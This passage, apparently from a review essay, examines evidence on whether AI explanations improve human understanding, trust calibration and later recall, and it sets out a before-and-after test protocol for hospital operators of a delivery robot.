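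These results are a good reason to expect operators to like such tools, but both are ratings. Participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment often felt they understood the AI when they could hardly predict it. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign that a language model's answer was accurate. A fluent explanation could therefore raise both ratings even if it were false.

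The wider research on trust has the same weakness. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) reviews 90 studies: 60 measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. Such studies can show that explanations and trust are correlated, but researchers also have to check what people do when the system is wrong to find out whether the trust is deserved.

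A fair trial of a debriefing chatbot would compare it with a written page containing the same facts. Otherwise, any benefit might come from the facts rather than the conversation. Afterwards, both groups would predict the system's decisions on new cases without help. The trial should also give some people a chatbot whose notes contain a false reason. If they are just as confident as everyone else, the organisation will know that its operators can't detect a bad explanation by talking to the chatbot.

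### Are poor tasks and displays to blame?

People who think explanations help can reasonably reply that many of these experiments gave explanations little chance to work. Participants were often new to the task, looked at a crowded display for a few minutes and never found out whether they were right.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for this reply. It re-examines the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and finds that the typical study had one session, 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only 10 of the papers included groups that received such feedback.

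In studies that provided explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but the plausible range was −0.18 to 0.48, so there may have been no benefit. The two kinds of study differed by 0.60, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Perhaps people need to see how often explained decisions turn out to be wrong before they can use explanations well.

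This is encouraging for debriefings, where people usually know how the event ended. But none of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so some other difference between the studies with and without it could explain the result. Participants who received feedback also got it on many cases in quick succession. A debriefing covers a few decisions, sometimes days later, and Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

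Experimental evidence also suggests that the display matters. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who could see the pricing formula were too busy reading it to notice the odd apartments. In their last experiment, they added a message flagging the unusual apartments. People who saw the formula then corrected its mistakes about as well as people who didn't. So the poor display explained why showing the formula had done harm, but fixing the display didn't make seeing the formula an advantage.

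In an earlier experiment in the series, participants estimated each price before they saw the formula's answer. Those who could see the formula were better at correcting its errors than those who could see it in the first two experiments. The researchers suggest that estimating first may explain the improvement, but they did not test this. The result gives some support to having people write down what they expect before a debriefing shows them the system's reason.

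The choice of participants and task also matters. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports experiments with experts doing real tasks from their own fields. Some got only the AI's predictions, while others also got heatmaps similar to saliency maps. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate with heatmaps was one-fifth of the rate without them. This large effect is good evidence against the view that explanations only make people overconfident.

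A likely reason for the difference is that some explanations are easy to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help people make better decisions when they make the AI's answer easier to verify, and that most explanations don't. If a system marks a spot on an engine part as a nick, an inspector can check that spot for a raised edge. But a loan officer whose bank's program attributes a refusal to income and missed payments can confirm both facts and still not know whether refusing the loan was right, so the explanation may only make the decision seem more reasonable.

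The reply therefore explains many of the poor results about decisions, but it is less convincing about prediction. Baer and colleagues gave people practice, immediate feedback and a simple rule. One group also received a fully correct explanation, yet more than half of that group predicted fewer than 16 of the 20 curves correctly. The abstract curves did deprive people of the knowledge that real operators bring to their work, but operators also deal with systems much more complicated than a single peak or valley.

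### Testing again after a few weeks

Operators need to remember what they learned in a debriefing until the next mission, and perhaps for months, but very little of this research tests whether they do. Most of the experiments show people an explanation alongside the decision they have to make or predict, and the typical study in the review by Berger and colleagues ended after one session. The median participant in the study by Baer and colleagues finished in about 12 minutes. Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations of past decisions helped people with new ones, but on the same occasion. In the experiment with reward bars and saliency maps, participants showed no sign of predicting better as they saw more explained decisions.

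Some kinds of explanation may be harder to remember than others. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested people both with the explanation in front of them and from memory. People who had learned decision rules predicted significantly less accurately from memory, but those who had learned the weight of each input did not show the same drop. With the explanation in view, weights helped more with the wines, where each input had a roughly steady effect, and rules helped more with the mushrooms, where the pattern was less regular. An operator who will need a rule later should probably keep a written copy.

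Mitchell and colleagues argue that people become less able to supervise AI as they rely on it more, because they get less practice at the work and at noticing errors. Their position paper draws on many kinds of automation, so it doesn't establish how quickly this happens to someone who supervises a particular system, but the argument is still a good reason to test people more than once.

A hospital could test its debriefings with little more than recorded deliveries:

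1. **Before the session,** each operator predicts the robot's route in 20 recorded deliveries, without seeing the answers.
2. **During the session,** half of the operators see the replay and the explanation. The other half spend the same time on the replay alone.
3. **Afterwards,** everyone predicts 20 different deliveries. They also say what would happen if someone changed one detail in each of five cases, choose whether to accept or override ten routes, and describe in a sentence or two how the robot decides.
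4. **Four weeks later,** everyone repeats the test with new deliveries.

The sets of deliveries should be equally difficult, which the hospital can arrange by assigning all the recordings to sets at random. Some operators go without the explanation during the study because people may improve just by watching the robot or getting used to the test. They can have the explanation afterwards.

One operator's improvement is hard to measure this way. A rise from 11 correct answers out of 20 to 14 could easily be luck, because the two scores have to differ by about six before luck becomes unlikely. If ten operators improve by similar amounts, an average rise of about two would be enough. Comparing two groups takes more people, so a small hospital may need to pool its results with other hospitals that use the same robot.

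The test should use one version of the robot's software throughout, because an update could lower the scores of operators who remember the debriefing perfectly.
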